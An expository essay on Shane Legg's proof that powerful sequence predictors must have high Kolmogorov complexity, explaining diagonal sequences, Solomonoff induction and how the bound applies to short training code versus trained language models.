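# Short Training Code, Large Data and the Proof That Powerful Predictors Must Be Complex

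## Training code, data, weights and how complexity is measured

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. Its predictions depend on a very large set of numbers called weights. A separate program, the training code, produces the weights by processing a large body of text. The training code can be short. *nanoGPT*, a public repository that reproduces the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2, consists mainly of a training loop and a model definition, each about 300 lines long.

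In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Shane Legg (2006) proved that any program able to learn every sequence up to a given level of complexity must itself be about that complex. He concluded that "only very complex algorithms can be truly powerful predictors". This seems to conflict with the fact that language models predict English prose, French verse and computer code, since six hundred lines of training code is not a complex program by any ordinary standard. Whether the conflict is real depends on what "complex" means and on whether one measures the training code or the trained model. The same question matters for the idea of a seed, a small initial program meant to improve itself into a far more capable one. Training code looks like a candidate because it is small and produces something far more capable.

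### Predicting the next symbol

A predictor is a program that takes the symbols seen so far in a sequence and returns a guess at the next one. It must return a guess for every input, so a program that runs forever on some inputs does not count. The symbols might be letters or words, but Legg uses 0s and 1s. This doesn't limit the definition, because computers store text in that form anyway. In Legg's definition, a predictor can learn a sequence if, from some point onward, it makes no more errors. It may make a great many errors before that point, and nobody has to know when the point has come.

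Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) argue in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* that any problem of inductive inference, meaning drawing conclusions from limited observations, can be turned into predicting a sequence. For example, if a text contains a question followed by its answer, a program that correctly predicts the words of the answer has answered the question.

Andrej Karpathy's *microgpt* (2026) is a small example of training code, with 200 lines of Python that produce a tiny language model of first names. The data are about 32,000 names, such as emma and olivia, written in 27 symbols, which are the letters a to z plus a marker for the beginning and end of a name. The script first sets up a neural network, which is in effect a long formula with 4,192 adjustable numbers called weights. Given the letters e, m, m, the formula produces 27 probabilities, one for each symbol that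 might come next. Because the weights start out random, these probabilities are at first no better than guesses.

Training repeats one step a thousand times. The script picks a name, runs the network through it letter by letter, and computes a score called the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigned to the correct next symbol, averaged over the name. The loss is 0 if the network always assigns the correct symbol a probability of 1, and about 3.3 if it assigns all 27 symbols equal probability. The script then uses calculus to find whether slightly increasing each of the 4,192 weights would raise or lower the loss, and shifts each weight a little in the direction that lowers it. By the end the loss is around 2.37, roughly equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among 11 equally likely symbols. Each step uses one name, so training uses only about a thousand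 of the 32,000 names.

After training, the weights stay fixed. The model then generates plausible names, such as "kamon" and "vialan", one letter at a time, using the letters it has already produced as input. Training on a file of city names or short poems instead of first names produces a different predictor, with no other change to the code. Commercial models use trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), hundreds of billions of weights and many engineering refinements, but according to Karpathy, none of this changes the core algorithm.

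Training code is the program that sets up a network and adjusts its weights on data. It includes neither the data nor the finished weights. A trained model is the fixed predictor that results from running training code on particular data, and it consists of the network's formula with the final weights filled in. It returns probabilities, whereas Legg's predictors return a single guess, but we can get a single guess from it by taking the most probable symbol. Training code can also run directly on the sequence to be predicted, with no earlier data, and adjust the weights after each new symbol. Used this way, it is an online learner, which is also a predictor but a different one from any trained model that the same code might produce.

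### Kolmogorov complexity

Legg measures complexity by program length. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and halts. Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently arrived at the idea in the 1960s (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008, *Algorithmic Information Theory*).

The string 01 repeated a million times is two million bits long, but a program of the form "print 01, n times" reproduces it, and only the number n grows with the string. *Two-Dimensional Kolmogorov Complexity and Validation of the Coding Theorem Method by Compressibility* (2012) uses the same example and puts the growth at about log₂(n) bits. For a million repetitions, n takes about 20 bits on top of a fixed instruction, and doubling the length of the string adds one more bit.

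Suppose you toss a fair coin a million times and write 1 for heads and 0 for tails. A program can always print the result by quoting it in full, which takes slightly more than a million bits. Almost certainly, no program much shorter than that can print it, because there are far fewer short programs than strings. There are 2^1,000,000 strings of this length, but fewer than 2^999,980 programs shorter than 999,980 bits, and each prints at most one string. So fewer than one string in a million has a program more than 20 bits shorter than the string itself. In general, the chance that a sequence of coin tosses has a program more than k bits shorter than the sequence is below 2^−k.

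It is hard to tell from looking at a string whether a short program can print it. The digits of π look as random as coin tosses, but a short program can print them. A program that prints only the first million digits needs little more than that code and the number one million.

This measure applies to infinite sequences and predictors as well as strings. The complexity of an infinite sequence is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. The complexity of a predictor is the length of the shortest program that makes the same predictions on every input, so comments and clumsy code don't add to it. A predictor that fills a disk could in principle be simple, if some short program behaves identically.

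Measuring complexity this way requires choosing a programming language, or more abstractly a universal machine, which is a computer able to run any program. Switching languages changes the complexity of a string by at most a constant that is the same for every string. Grünwald and Vitányi illustrate this with LISP and Java. Given the shortest Java program for a string x, a LISP programmer can write a translator that runs Java code and attach the Java program to it. The result is a LISP program that produces x, so the LISP complexity of x exceeds its Java complexity by at most the length of the translator. The same argument works in the other direction. Because of this constant, Grünwald and Vitányi regard the theory as one about strings of increasing length, and consider it not very meaningful to say that a single string has a complexity of exactly so many bits.

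Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, warns that the constant bounding the disagreement between two machines' complexity measures can matter. For two fixed machines, the disagreement per symbol shrinks toward zero as the string grows, but if the machines are chosen after the string, their disagreement can be arbitrarily large. For example, a language could include a one-letter command that prints a particular sequence of a million coin tosses.

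This matters in practice when people count lines of training code. Willison (2025), in *nanochat*, puts Karpathy's nanochat, a full ChatGPT-style system, at around 8,000 lines. But those lines use PyTorch, a large software library for neural networks, and a count starting from a bare machine would have to include the parts of PyTorch they use. The 200 lines of microgpt are a cleaner case because they need only Python. A theorem that holds "up to a constant", as Legg's does, is informative only when the complexities involved are well above that constant.

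Another difficulty is that no program can compute K. If one could, we could write a second program that goes through all strings in order and prints the first one whose complexity is at least a billion bits. Besides the routine for computing K, which has a fixed length, this program would need little more than the number one billion, which takes a few dozen bits to write. A program much shorter than a billion bits would then print a string that no program shorter than a billion bits can print, which is a contradiction. If the routine is itself very long, the same argument works with a larger number, because the number of bits needed to write a number grows much more slowly than the number.

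Trying every program, shortest first, until one prints x does not solve this problem, because some programs run forever. No program can compute in general which programs stop and which run forever, facts known as halting information. So the search cannot always tell a program that will never stop from one that has not stopped yet.

K can still be bounded from above. The length of any program that prints x is an upper bound on K(x), and so is the length of a compressed copy of x plus the length of the decompressor. There is no general way to rule out a shorter program. The size of a weights file is therefore only an upper bound on the complexity of the weights, and the true value may be lower by an unknown amount.

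Finally, K ignores running time. A ten-line program counts the same whether it finishes at once or would need longer than the age of the universe. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, criticize K for assuming an observer with unlimited computing capacity. One of their examples is the cryptographic random number generator, which stretches a short secret key into a long stream of bits. The stream has low Kolmogorov complexity, since the key and the generator suffice to print it. Yet if such generators are as strong as cryptographers believe, no reasonably fast program without the key can predict the next bit noticeably better than a coin toss. Legg deliberately gives predictors unlimited time and storage.

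### Complexity given something else

The conditional complexity K(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when given y as input, not counting the length of y. *Kolmogorov Complexity and Information Content* (2017) quotes Kolmogorov as wanting such a quantity because in practice we mostly care about how much information one object conveys about another. The natural measure of how much y conveys about x is K(x) minus K(x|y), the amount by which having y shortens the shortest program for x.

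Let x be the million coin tosses. If y is a copy of x, or x with every 0 and 1 exchanged, then K(x|y) is tiny, because the program only has to copy its input or flip each bit. If y is the record of a million other tosses, it almost certainly doesn't help, and K(x|y) is about as large as K(x). Joining a program that prints y to a program that turns y into x gives a program that prints x, so K(x) is at most K(y) plus K(x|y) plus a constant.

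The microgpt script shows how easily the two quantities get mixed up. Its 200 lines do not include the 32,000 names, which the script downloads from a web address when it runs. A self-contained script would have to include the names too, or at least the thousand or so that training uses.

### Solomonoff induction

Program length can be used for prediction as well as for measuring simplicity. The method Solomonoff proposed in 1964 takes every program whose output begins with the symbols seen so far and weights its prediction of the next symbol by 2^−ℓ, where ℓ is the program's length in bits. This weight is the probability that ℓ coin tosses would spell out the program. A 100-bit program therefore counts 1,024 times as much as a 110-bit one. The method drops a program as soon as its output disagrees with the observed sequence. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff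 Induction* (2025) defines M(x) as the sum of these weights over all programs whose output begins with x, and the probability that the next bit is 1 as M(x1) divided by M(x). On any sequence that a program can generate, the probability that this method gives to the correct next bit approaches 1.

No computer can run it. Computing the sum means checking every program, including those that run forever without producing the symbols in question, and identifying these would require solving the halting problem. A computer can approach M(x) from below by running more programs for longer. But the prediction is a ratio of two such sums, and Sterkenburg points out that successive approximations to it may not improve at each step.

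Rathmanner and Hutter hold that Solomonoff has arguably solved the problem of formalizing optimal inductive inference, and they treat his method as a gold standard for practical methods to approximate. Sterkenburg is skeptical because, for any prediction method that a computer can run, one can choose a universal machine and a limit on computing time under which that method counts as an approximation to Solomonoff's. Calling a method an approximation therefore tells us very little about it. This limited objection seems right, and it applies to language models too.

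Legg used the ideal, M, as a point of comparison. M can be defined in one line, but no computer can carry out that definition, so M does not count as a predictor and its brevity does not contradict the theorem. Legg asked whether a program that does run could be comparably short and general.

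## The proof that powerful predictors must be complex

Legg's short proof constructs a sequence by running a predictor and always writing down the opposite of what it guesses. Sterkenburg traces this method to Hilary Putnam, who used it in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's attempt at a formal logic of induction. Putnam argued that no computable method can eventually pick up every computable pattern. Legg went further by asking how complex the sequence that defeats a given predictor is, which turns the impossibility result into a bound on the predictor's size.

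### What counts as learning a sequence

Let x₁x₂x₃… be an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s, and let p(x₁…xₙ) be predictor p's guess for the next symbol after seeing the first n. By Legg's definition, p learns the sequence if there is some number m such that p(x₁…xₙ) = xₙ₊₁ for every n ≥ m.

Legg considers only computable sequences, those that some program can write out symbol by symbol for ever. This excludes no sequence that a predictor could learn. Leshem (2026) explains why in *Universal Individual-Sequence Prediction with a Primitive-Recursive Superpredictor*. Suppose a predictor makes no errors on some sequence after the first million symbols. A program can store those million symbols, then repeatedly use the predictor to get the next symbol and write it down. That program generates the whole sequence, so the sequence is computable.

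Conversely, every computable sequence has a predictor that learns it (Legg's Lemma 3.1). If a program q generates the sequence, the predictor counts the symbols it has seen, runs q until q has written one more, and predicts that symbol. This predictor is never wrong and is only a fixed number of bits longer than q. Predicting a sequence therefore never requires a predictor much more complex than the sequence itself.

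### Simple predictors of complex sequences

A predictor can be far simpler than the sequence it learns. For example, a sequence of a million coin tosses followed by 0s forever has a complexity of about a million bits, because a program that generates it can be stopped after a million symbols to recover the tosses. A predictor that always guesses 0 makes about half a million errors on the tosses and none afterwards, so by the definition it has learned the sequence. Legg's Lemma 3.2 shows that this works for an opening string of any complexity.

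The example seems unfair because all the complexity is in an opening stretch that the predictor can get right only by luck. *Machine Super Intelligence*, Legg's doctoral thesis (2008), gives a better example, in which the same million tosses repeat forever. However much you cut off the front, the rest still has a complexity of nearly a million bits. Yet one short predictor learns every sequence of this kind. It goes through pairs of numbers (a, b), in the order (1,1), (1,2), (2,1), (1,3) and so on, and checks whether the symbols so far consist of an opening stretch of length a followed by a repeating block of length b. It then guesses that the first pattern that fits will continue. The predictor doesn't have to contain the million tosses because it can copy them from its input.

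So we can infer little about how complex a predictor must be from the complexity of the one sequence it predicts. Legg's bound applies to predictors that must learn a whole class of sequences. For each number n, let C_n be the set of computable sequences of complexity at most n bits, and let P_n be the set of predictors that can learn every sequence in C_n. Could a predictor of a few thousand bits belong to P_n when n is a million?

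### The diagonal sequence

For any predictor p, there is an infinite sequence, called the diagonal sequence of p, in which p guesses every symbol wrong. Its first symbol is the opposite of what p guesses on the empty input, and each later symbol is the opposite of what p guesses after seeing all the symbols before it.

One predictor guesses whichever symbol has been more common so far, and guesses 0 when there is a tie. The counts start tied, so it guesses 0, and the diagonal sequence starts with 1. Now 1 is more common, so it guesses 1, and the next symbol is 0. That restores the tie, and the pattern repeats. The diagonal sequence is therefore 101010…, and the predictor gets every symbol wrong.

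Leshem shows that the majority rule reaches the lowest possible error rate for tosses of a biased coin, without being given the bias. If the coin lands heads 70% of the time, the rule's error rate settles at 30%. But the rule cannot detect when symbols alternate.

Other predictors, including Legg's predictor for repeating blocks, easily learn 101010…. Legg's predictor has its own diagonal sequence, which cannot end up repeating a block forever, because the predictor would then learn it. One could patch the majority rule by adding an exception for 101010…, but the patched program is a new predictor with a new diagonal sequence, and each further patch makes the program longer.

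We can generate a diagonal sequence with the shortest program for p plus a wrapper that runs p, flips its guess, adds the result to the sequence and repeats. The wrapper is the same for every p, so if it is c bits long, the sequence has a complexity of at most K(p) + c. This is the second half of Legg's Lemma 3.3, and the rest of the proof depends on it.

The construction works only if p returns a guess for every input, which is why Legg requires this of a predictor. If p ran for ever on some input, the wrapper would too, and the sequence would stop there. Sterkenburg suggests viewing the mathematical framework behind Solomonoff's method, which no program can carry out, as an attempt to avoid this construction.

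### The lower bound

Legg's main theorem (Theorem 4.3) is that every predictor in P_n has a complexity of at least n, up to a constant. A predictor p in P_n can learn every sequence whose complexity is n or less. It cannot learn its own diagonal sequence, because it gets every symbol of that sequence wrong, so the diagonal sequence must have a complexity greater than n. That complexity is also at most K(p) + c, so K(p) is greater than n − c.

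For example, suppose the wrapper takes 500 bits and a predictor takes 10,000. The predictor's diagonal sequence then has a complexity of at most 10,500 bits, so the predictor is not in P_n for any n of 10,500 or more. A predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to a million bits must take at least 999,500 bits. Better programming or a faster computer cannot lower this bound.

The same proof would work if learning a sequence meant predicting just 1% of its symbols correctly in the long run, because p gets every symbol of its diagonal sequence wrong. So the bound doesn't come from the strictness of the definition of learning, under which a predictor that forever errs once in a billion symbols has not "learned" the sequence.

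A predictor belongs to P_n only if it learns every sequence in C_n, so failing on a single one, however contrived, excludes it. The theorem does not estimate how many of the other sequences such a predictor can learn. A short predictor may learn a great many sequences, some of them far more complex than itself.

### A predictor that matches the bound

Legg's lower bound is almost exact, because he also describes a predictor in P_n whose complexity is only slightly more than n (Lemma 4.2).

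The natural way to build a powerful predictor is to run every program of up to n bits, drop those whose output disagrees with the symbols seen so far, and use one of the remaining programs to predict the next symbol. The predictor does not have to store these programs, because a short routine can list all strings of up to n bits. But it is hard to know how long to wait for them, because no routine can always tell a slow program from one that will never write its next symbol. Waiting for all of them may take forever, and a predictor must always answer. If it sets a deadline, it may miss sequences whose programs are too slow to meet it.

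Legg solves this by building one number into the predictor. Let h be the number of programs of at most n bits that produce output forever. After seeing k symbols, the predictor runs all programs of at most n bits in parallel until h of them have each written k + 1 symbols. This eventually happens because the h endless programs all reach that length. The predictor then searches these outputs for one that begins with the k observed symbols, and predicts the symbol that comes next in it. If more than one output fits, it uses the program that comes first in a fixed ordering. If none fits, it predicts a fixed symbol.

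A toy case shows why the errors stop. There are 15 strings of at most 3 bits. Suppose that, as programs, four of them write forever, one writes 50 symbols and stalls, another writes 200 symbols and stalls, and the other nine write nothing. Then h is 4. Early on, the two that will stall may be among the first four to produce the next symbol, ahead of a slower program that generates the true sequence, and the predictor may guess wrongly. After 200 symbols, only the four endless programs can produce the next one. Any two of these whose sequences differ must first differ at some finite position. Once the predictor has also passed the last of these positions, it makes no more errors. It can't detect that it has reached this stage, and the definition doesn't require it to.

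There are 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1 strings of at most n bits, so h is below 2ⁿ⁺¹ and fits into n + 1 bits. Marking where the number ends takes about 2 log₂(n + 1) more bits, and the rest of the program has a fixed length. If n is a million, the program consists of about a million bits for h, about 40 to mark its end, and the fixed code. The simplest predictor in P_n therefore has a complexity of roughly n.

Almost all of this length is h, which can't be shortened much. If a considerably shorter program could print h, we could replace h with that program, and the predictor would be shorter than the lower bound Legg proved. So the number h has a complexity of about n.

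The count h is valuable because it packs a lot of halting information into few bits. *The Halting Probability Omega* explains how this works for the simpler question of which programs stop. If you know how many of N programs stop, which takes about log₂ N bits, you can run them all in parallel until that many have stopped, and then you know the rest never will. *Relativity of Depth and Sophistication* (2020) compares this count with a table that holds a separate yes or no for each program. For programs of up to 29 bits, the table has more than a billion entries, while the count takes about 30 bits. Legg's h counts programs that write for ever instead of programs that stop. His predictor is therefore right only eventually, because the first h programs to reach a given length may include some that will stall later.

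The predictor needs no such number if every program is certain to answer. Primitive recursive programs, for example, always finish because the number of times each loop repeats is fixed before the loop begins. Legg notes that some predictors can learn any sequence such programs can compute. One such predictor goes down a list of all primitive recursive programs and follows the first one that fits the symbols so far. Each error eliminates at least one program, and the right program has a finite position in the list, so the number of errors is finite. This predictor has a fixed size, although the sequences it learns can be arbitrarily complex.

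Leshem constructs a related predictor whose long-run error rate on any sequence is no worse than that of any primitive recursive predictor. The approach cannot extend to all programs that always halt, because no program can list them all without including some that sometimes fail to halt. Legg's predictor uses h to get around this.

Legg's predictor exists for large n, but no general method can find it, because no program can compute h from n. Legg also proved that any consistent formal system able to state that a particular predictor belongs to P_n has a threshold for n above which it cannot prove any true statement of this kind. The threshold is on the order of 1,000 for reasonable systems.

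### Single sequences that defeat every short predictor

The diagonal argument constructs a sequence that a given predictor cannot learn, but it leaves open whether another short predictor could learn that sequence. Legg also proves that for every n there is a single sequence, with a complexity of about n, that no predictor shorter than n bits can learn (Theorem 6.1).

To build it, he first combines all predictors shorter than n bits into one. At each step, the combined predictor copies the guess of the predictor that has made the fewest errors so far. Some programs this short are not predictors because they fail to answer on some inputs. As before, the combined predictor handles this by storing the number of genuine predictors, which takes about n bits.

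The combined predictor is wrong at every step of its diagonal sequence, so the predictor it copies at that step is wrong too. The copied predictor is always the one with the fewest errors so far, and there are only finitely many predictors, so all their error counts grow without limit. None of them ever learns the sequence. The sequence's complexity is at most about n, because it is computed from the combined predictor, which needs only about n bits.

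A predictor needs about n bits of its own to learn this sequence, even if it can observe an unlimited stretch of it. Legg concludes that these bits must be special information that the predictor cannot get by observing the sequence. Such sequences are also extremely slow to compute, because a tiny predictor can learn any sequence whose symbols a program can produce reasonably quickly. However, a version of the bound also holds for complexity measures that take running time into account.

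### Randomised predictors

The wrapper defeats p because it can run p to find out what p will guess. It can't do this if p decides by tossing a coin. A predictor that guesses at random gets about half the symbols right on any sequence, which is better than getting none right.

But the wrapper can still compute the probability that p will guess 1 at each step, and write whichever symbol p is less likely to guess. As Legg points out, p then does no better on this sequence than a predictor that guesses entirely at random. So p has not learned the sequence, and because the wrapper is a fixed program, the bound on complexity still holds. The same construction works for a predictor that reports probabilities instead of guessing, as language models do.

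If a program can only approximate p's probabilities, it cannot always determine whether a probability is above or below 1/2. Leshem's version of the proof approximates each probability to within 1/6. If the approximation is at least 1/2, the true probability of a 1 is above 1/3, and the program writes 0. Otherwise it writes 1. The predictor's expected error is then at least 1/3 at every step, while a deterministic predictor that outputs the sequence is never wrong. A closer approximation can raise this lower bound from 1/3 to any value below 1/2.

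Legg credits the statistician A. P. Dawid with noting such limits on probabilistic forecasting in 1985. Dawid observed that every statistical forecasting system is uncalibrated on some sequences, meaning that its stated probabilities do not match how often things happen. He did not measure the complexity of those sequences.

### What the theorem assumes

Legg gives the predictor unlimited computing time and storage, lets it see as much of the sequence as it needs, and allows it any finite number of errors before its predictions must all be correct. The bound still holds without some of these advantages, because the theorem also covers predictors with limited time.

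At each step, the predictor receives only the symbols of the sequence so far. Legg, Poland and Zeugmann (2008) make this explicit when they restate the theorem in *On the Limits of Learning with Computational Models*: apart from the complete history, "there is no side information available". The first half of their paper allows a learner to receive additional inputs, but they drop these before turning to the limits of computable predictors.

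The theorem therefore does not cover a program that can consult outside data, such as an encyclopedia or a collection of other sequences, while it makes its predictions. If a predictor instead contains what it needs from such data, that content is part of the program and counts toward K(p), whether a programmer typed it in or another program extracted it.

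## What the proof says about training code and about the trained model

Legg's theorem applies to predictors. Training code alone is not a predictor, because it outputs a file of weights rather than a guess at the next symbol. To apply the bound, we first have to decide which program makes the predictions.

We can use the same few hundred lines of training code to predict a sequence in three ways. We can run the code directly on the sequence as an online learner, train a model on other data and freeze its weights before it predicts, or let the trained model keep adjusting its weights as it predicts. The resulting predictors differ in complexity and fail on different sequences.

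### Training code run directly on the sequence

The training code, A, can be run as an online learner. The resulting program starts with an untrained network, adjusts the weights on each symbol of the sequence in turn, and guesses whichever symbol the network currently gives the higher probability. Each adjustment takes a limited amount of arithmetic, so the program always produces a guess and therefore counts as a predictor in Legg's sense. It consists of A and a few instructions for feeding in the symbols, so its complexity is at most K(A) plus a constant.

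We can write out its diagonal sequence by running it. We take the untrained network's probabilities for the next symbol, write down the less probable symbol, train the network on it, and repeat. Each update raises the probability of the symbol just written, but the next symbol is again the less probable one. Sterkenburg states the result in terms of loss. The network never gives the correct symbol a probability above 1/2, so it loses at least one bit per symbol, and its total loss grows without bound. A predictor that generates the sequence has zero loss. The diagonal sequence has complexity at most K(A) plus a constant, since A and the wrapper are enough to produce it.

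The theorem's bound applies to the program before it has read any of the sequence, and the theorem already allows the program to read as much of the sequence as it needs. The bound therefore doesn't rise during training, even if the network's weights absorb a great deal of information from a trillion symbols. On the diagonal sequence, the weights never become complex. A program containing A, the wrapper and the number k can reproduce the weights after k symbols by running the whole process again. If k is a trillion, it takes about 40 bits to write down. So although the weights may fill a disk, their complexity exceeds that of the training code by only a few dozen bits and a constant.

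### The complexity of a trained model

Let D be a collection of data separate from the sequence to be predicted, and let s be the random seed, a number that determines the random choices in training, such as the starting weights. Running the same code on the same data with the same seed gives the same weights, so the trained model is M = A(D, s). In practice, two such runs can differ slightly, for instance because parallel processors add numbers in a varying order, but we can include a record of those variations in s.

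To find an upper bound on the complexity of M, we need one program that makes the same predictions. Take the shortest program for A, the shortest program that prints D and the shortest program that prints s. Then add instructions to print D and s, run A on them, and use the resulting weights to predict. This program repeats the entire training run before every guess, which might take months, but K ignores running time. Its length shows that

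K(M) ≤ K(A) + K(D) + K(s) + O(1),

where O(1) stands for a constant that covers the connecting instructions. The computer must be able to tell where one of the joined programs ends and the next begins. This costs nothing extra if K counts only programs that mark their own end, as Finzi and colleagues define it. They give the general rule behind the inequality as K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c. Running a program f on an input x cannot produce anything more complex than f and x together, apart from a constant.

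If D and s are available as inputs, the program only has to contain A:

K(M|D, s) ≤ K(A) + O(1).

A language model has a short description in the sense that a short program can reconstruct it from its training data and random seed. For example, Karpathy's 200-line microgpt script can reconstruct all 4,192 weights exactly if you already have the file of first names and the seed. Without the names, the script describes how to make a predictor but doesn't determine which one you will get.

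Both inequalities give upper bounds on the complexity of M, which can be much lower. M cannot be more complex than its weights file plus the code that uses the file, even if D is a thousand times larger than the file. If a short program can print D, as with the digits of π, then M is simple too, however large its weights file is.

K(M) also depends only on the model's predictions, not on the file that stores its weights. Swapping two units in a network along with all their connections changes the file but none of the predictions. *SGD Through the Lens of Kolmogorov Complexity* (2021) notes that a network with random starting weights is complex as a list of numbers, although the function it computes may be simple.

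The term K(s) is usually tiny, because the training code generates all the random numbers it needs from a short random seed. It would be large if these numbers came from real coin tosses. Training code often shuffles the data before each pass, and specifying one random order of 32,000 names takes about 430,000 bits, so each pass would add that many. Such bits can end up in the weights. *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (2024) points out that trained networks contain random information left over from their starting weights and from the training procedure, and that no general method can remove it, because no program can always decide whether information is random. This information adds to K(M) to the extent that it affects the model's guesses, but it doesn't make them any better.

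Finzi and colleagues use the same reasoning to estimate how much information a network has learned. Listing the weights can greatly overstate this amount, particularly for a large model trained on little data, so they describe the training process instead. They count only the bits needed to encode the data, leaving out the training algorithm, the network's design and the random starting weights as small constants.

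### An example with round numbers

Suppose the training code takes 10^5 bits (12.5 kilobytes) and the weights take 10^11 bits (12.5 gigabytes). Suppose also that no shorter program makes the same predictions as the trained model, so K(M) is about 10^11. As before, the wrapper takes 500 bits.

The online learner's diagonal sequence has a complexity of at most 100,500 bits. So for any n of 100,500 or more, the online learner is not in P_n, the set of predictors that can learn every sequence of complexity up to n. The trained model's diagonal sequence may have a complexity of up to 100,000,000,500 bits, so the theorem excludes the model from P_n only when n is at least that large. When n is a billion, the theorem shows that the online learner is not in P_n but does not settle whether the trained model is.

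The inequality for K(M) also shows where the complexity came from. The code contributes at most 10^5 of the 10^11 bits, which is one part in a million, so the data and the random seed must supply the rest. (These figures are only illustrative, and measuring real models is a separate problem.)

The theorem leaves open a case in which the trained model could belong to P_n, but a simpler argument shows that it does not. Consider the sequence 01001000100001…, in which each run of 0s is one symbol longer than the last. A program of at most a few hundred bits can generate it. Language models read only a limited number of recent symbols, called the context window. Suppose the window holds a million symbols. Once the runs are longer than that, the window will sometimes contain only 0s when the next symbol is 0, and sometimes when the next symbol is 1. The model makes the same guess both times because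 its input is the same, so it makes at least one error in every such run, forever.

Legg foresaw such complications. He remarks that predictors with limited resources are a subset of the predictors he studies, so they face all the same limits and some new ones. The trained model in the example has a complexity of 10^11 bits, yet it fails to learn a sequence with a complexity of a few hundred bits. Its size removes one obstacle to membership in P_n, but its limited window is another.

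### A trained model that keeps learning

A frozen model can still respond to patterns in the sequence, because it receives the recent symbols as input. After 101010 it may well guess 1. But it can't change its weights, so symbols that have left the context window have no effect on its guesses.

If the model keeps training while it predicts, its weights can depend on much older symbols. This adds almost nothing to the program's complexity. A already contains the rule for adjusting weights, so the program for the continuing learner is the program for M plus a few instructions, and the same bound of K(A) + K(D) + K(s) + O(1) applies. In the example, the continuing learner's complexity is at most about 10^11 + 10^5 bits, even if we store the weights and the training code separately.

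On its diagonal sequence, the continuing learner adapts after every error and errs again at the next step. The wrapper can reproduce each adaptation because it runs the same code from the same starting weights. The sequence is again at most a constant more complex than the predictor, so learning during use does not noticeably raise the limit set by Legg's theorem.

It also doesn't help with the growing runs of 0s if the program has a fixed amount of memory. Such a program has a finite number of possible states, so in a long enough run of 0s it must return to an earlier state and then repeat the same cycle until the run ends. It was therefore already in the state it reaches just before the closing 1 at an earlier point in the run, when the next symbol was 0. It makes the same guess both times, so one of the guesses is wrong. Avoiding this requires memory that grows with the sequence, which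 Legg's definition allows but a network of fixed size lacks.

### The history of the sequence and data from outside

The word "data" has referred both to the history, which is the part of the sequence that has already appeared, and to an outside corpus, such as a collection of web pages, on which the model trained before the sequence began. The history is an input and adds nothing to the predictor's complexity, but anything the predictor retains from an outside corpus counts toward that complexity.

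The difference comes from what the wrapper must contain. To reverse a predictor's guesses, the wrapper must run the predictor. It produces the history itself, symbol by symbol, but it can't produce a corpus that came from somewhere else, so it must contain either the corpus or the weights trained on it. The diagonal sequence of a trained model can therefore be much more complex than that of an online learner.

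Legg and colleagues exclude side information such as the corpus, but their proof is easy to adapt to include it. We give the corpus D to the predictor, the wrapper and the programs that generate the sequences, and we measure all complexities given D. The same argument then shows that a predictor able to learn every sequence of complexity up to n given D must itself have a complexity of at least n given D, up to a constant.

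Given the corpus and the random seed, the trained model in the example has a complexity of about 10^5 bits. So does its diagonal sequence, on which the model is always wrong, because a short program can generate that sequence from the 12.5 kilobytes of training code, the seed and the corpus. Both are therefore simple given the corpus, though both can be complex without it. Short training code seems to escape the proof because we are measuring the code with the corpus supplied and the sequences without it.

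Even much more powerful side information would not change this. Sterkenburg notes that the diagonal argument still works when predictors can use a complete list of which programs halt, a list that no program could compute. It still works because the wrapper can use the list too.

A corpus can also be supplied as background knowledge, which at first seems to provide it without adding to the complexity. Rathmanner and Hutter describe two ways of giving background knowledge y to Solomonoff's method. The first measures the complexity of each hypothesis given y, which *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007) describes as placing y on an extra input tape. The second puts y before the sequence x and predicts how the combined sequence yx continues. Rathmanner and Hutter consider the two nearly equivalent in theory, since the information in y helps simplify the model of x either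 way.

We can do the same with training code by running the online learner on the corpus D followed by the sequence. If it processes D exactly as it would in training, it reaches the end of D with the trained model's weights, and then makes the same guesses as the trained model that keeps learning. This description of the predictor takes only 10^5 bits, and the corpus is part of the history.

This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the online learner benefits from the corpus only on sequences that begin with it. Any program that generates such a sequence can print D if we specify where to stop, so the sequence has a complexity of at least about K(D), which in the example is close to 10^11 bits or more. To belong to P_n for n equal to a billion, a predictor must learn every sequence of complexity up to a billion bits. None of those sequences begins with D, so the online learner has to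 start from its untrained network on all of them.

Putnam had earlier made a similar argument. He thought that his diagonal proof defeated Carnap's methods but spared a simple rule that scientists could follow. People propose hypotheses over time, and the rule always predicts with the earliest one that fits all the observations so far. The rule can be stated in one sentence, and it eventually settles on any correct computable hypothesis that someone proposes. Sterkenburg replies in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* that this rule depends on hypotheses supplied from outside. Once a particular supply counts as part of the method, the method has a diagonal sequence like any other, unless no program can compute the supply.

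Sterkenburg also discusses a suggestion by Kelly and colleagues that Putnam's rule is better seen as an architecture, a recipe for building particular methods. An architecture can be universal in the weak sense that, for every computable pattern, some method built from it will learn that pattern, although no single method learns them all. He objects that this gives Putnam's rule no advantage over Carnap's methods, because one can view those as products of an architecture too.

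Training code is like an architecture in this respect, and the trained models are like the particular methods, so one short program can lead to predictors of very different abilities. But training code for a network of fixed size lacks even this weak universality, because no corpus would enable the network to learn the growing runs of 0s.

### Whether deep learning escapes the bound

Legg's bound applies to deep learning, the training of large neural networks, even though six hundred lines of code seem to be enough for a powerful predictor. The code doesn't predict English until it has been trained on a corpus. If it is run on a sequence without that training, it is an online learner whose complexity is about the length of the code, and the bound applies to it at that complexity. Training on a corpus produces a different predictor, whose complexity includes what it took from the corpus.

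Deep learning obeys Legg's bound, as does every predictor that a computer can run, but the enormous size of language models doesn't confirm the theorem. A language model with a fixed context window fails on a sequence of a few hundred bits, so the theorem can't require its complexity to be more than a few hundred bits. Its actual complexity is vastly greater, and something else must explain that.

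Legg's proof that a powerful predictor must be complex does not imply that someone must write a complex program. The proof sets a minimum length for the predictor but does not restrict where the bits come from. In the example, programmers wrote 10^5 bits, and nearly all of the remaining bits came from a corpus written mostly by people who were not thinking about building a predictor.

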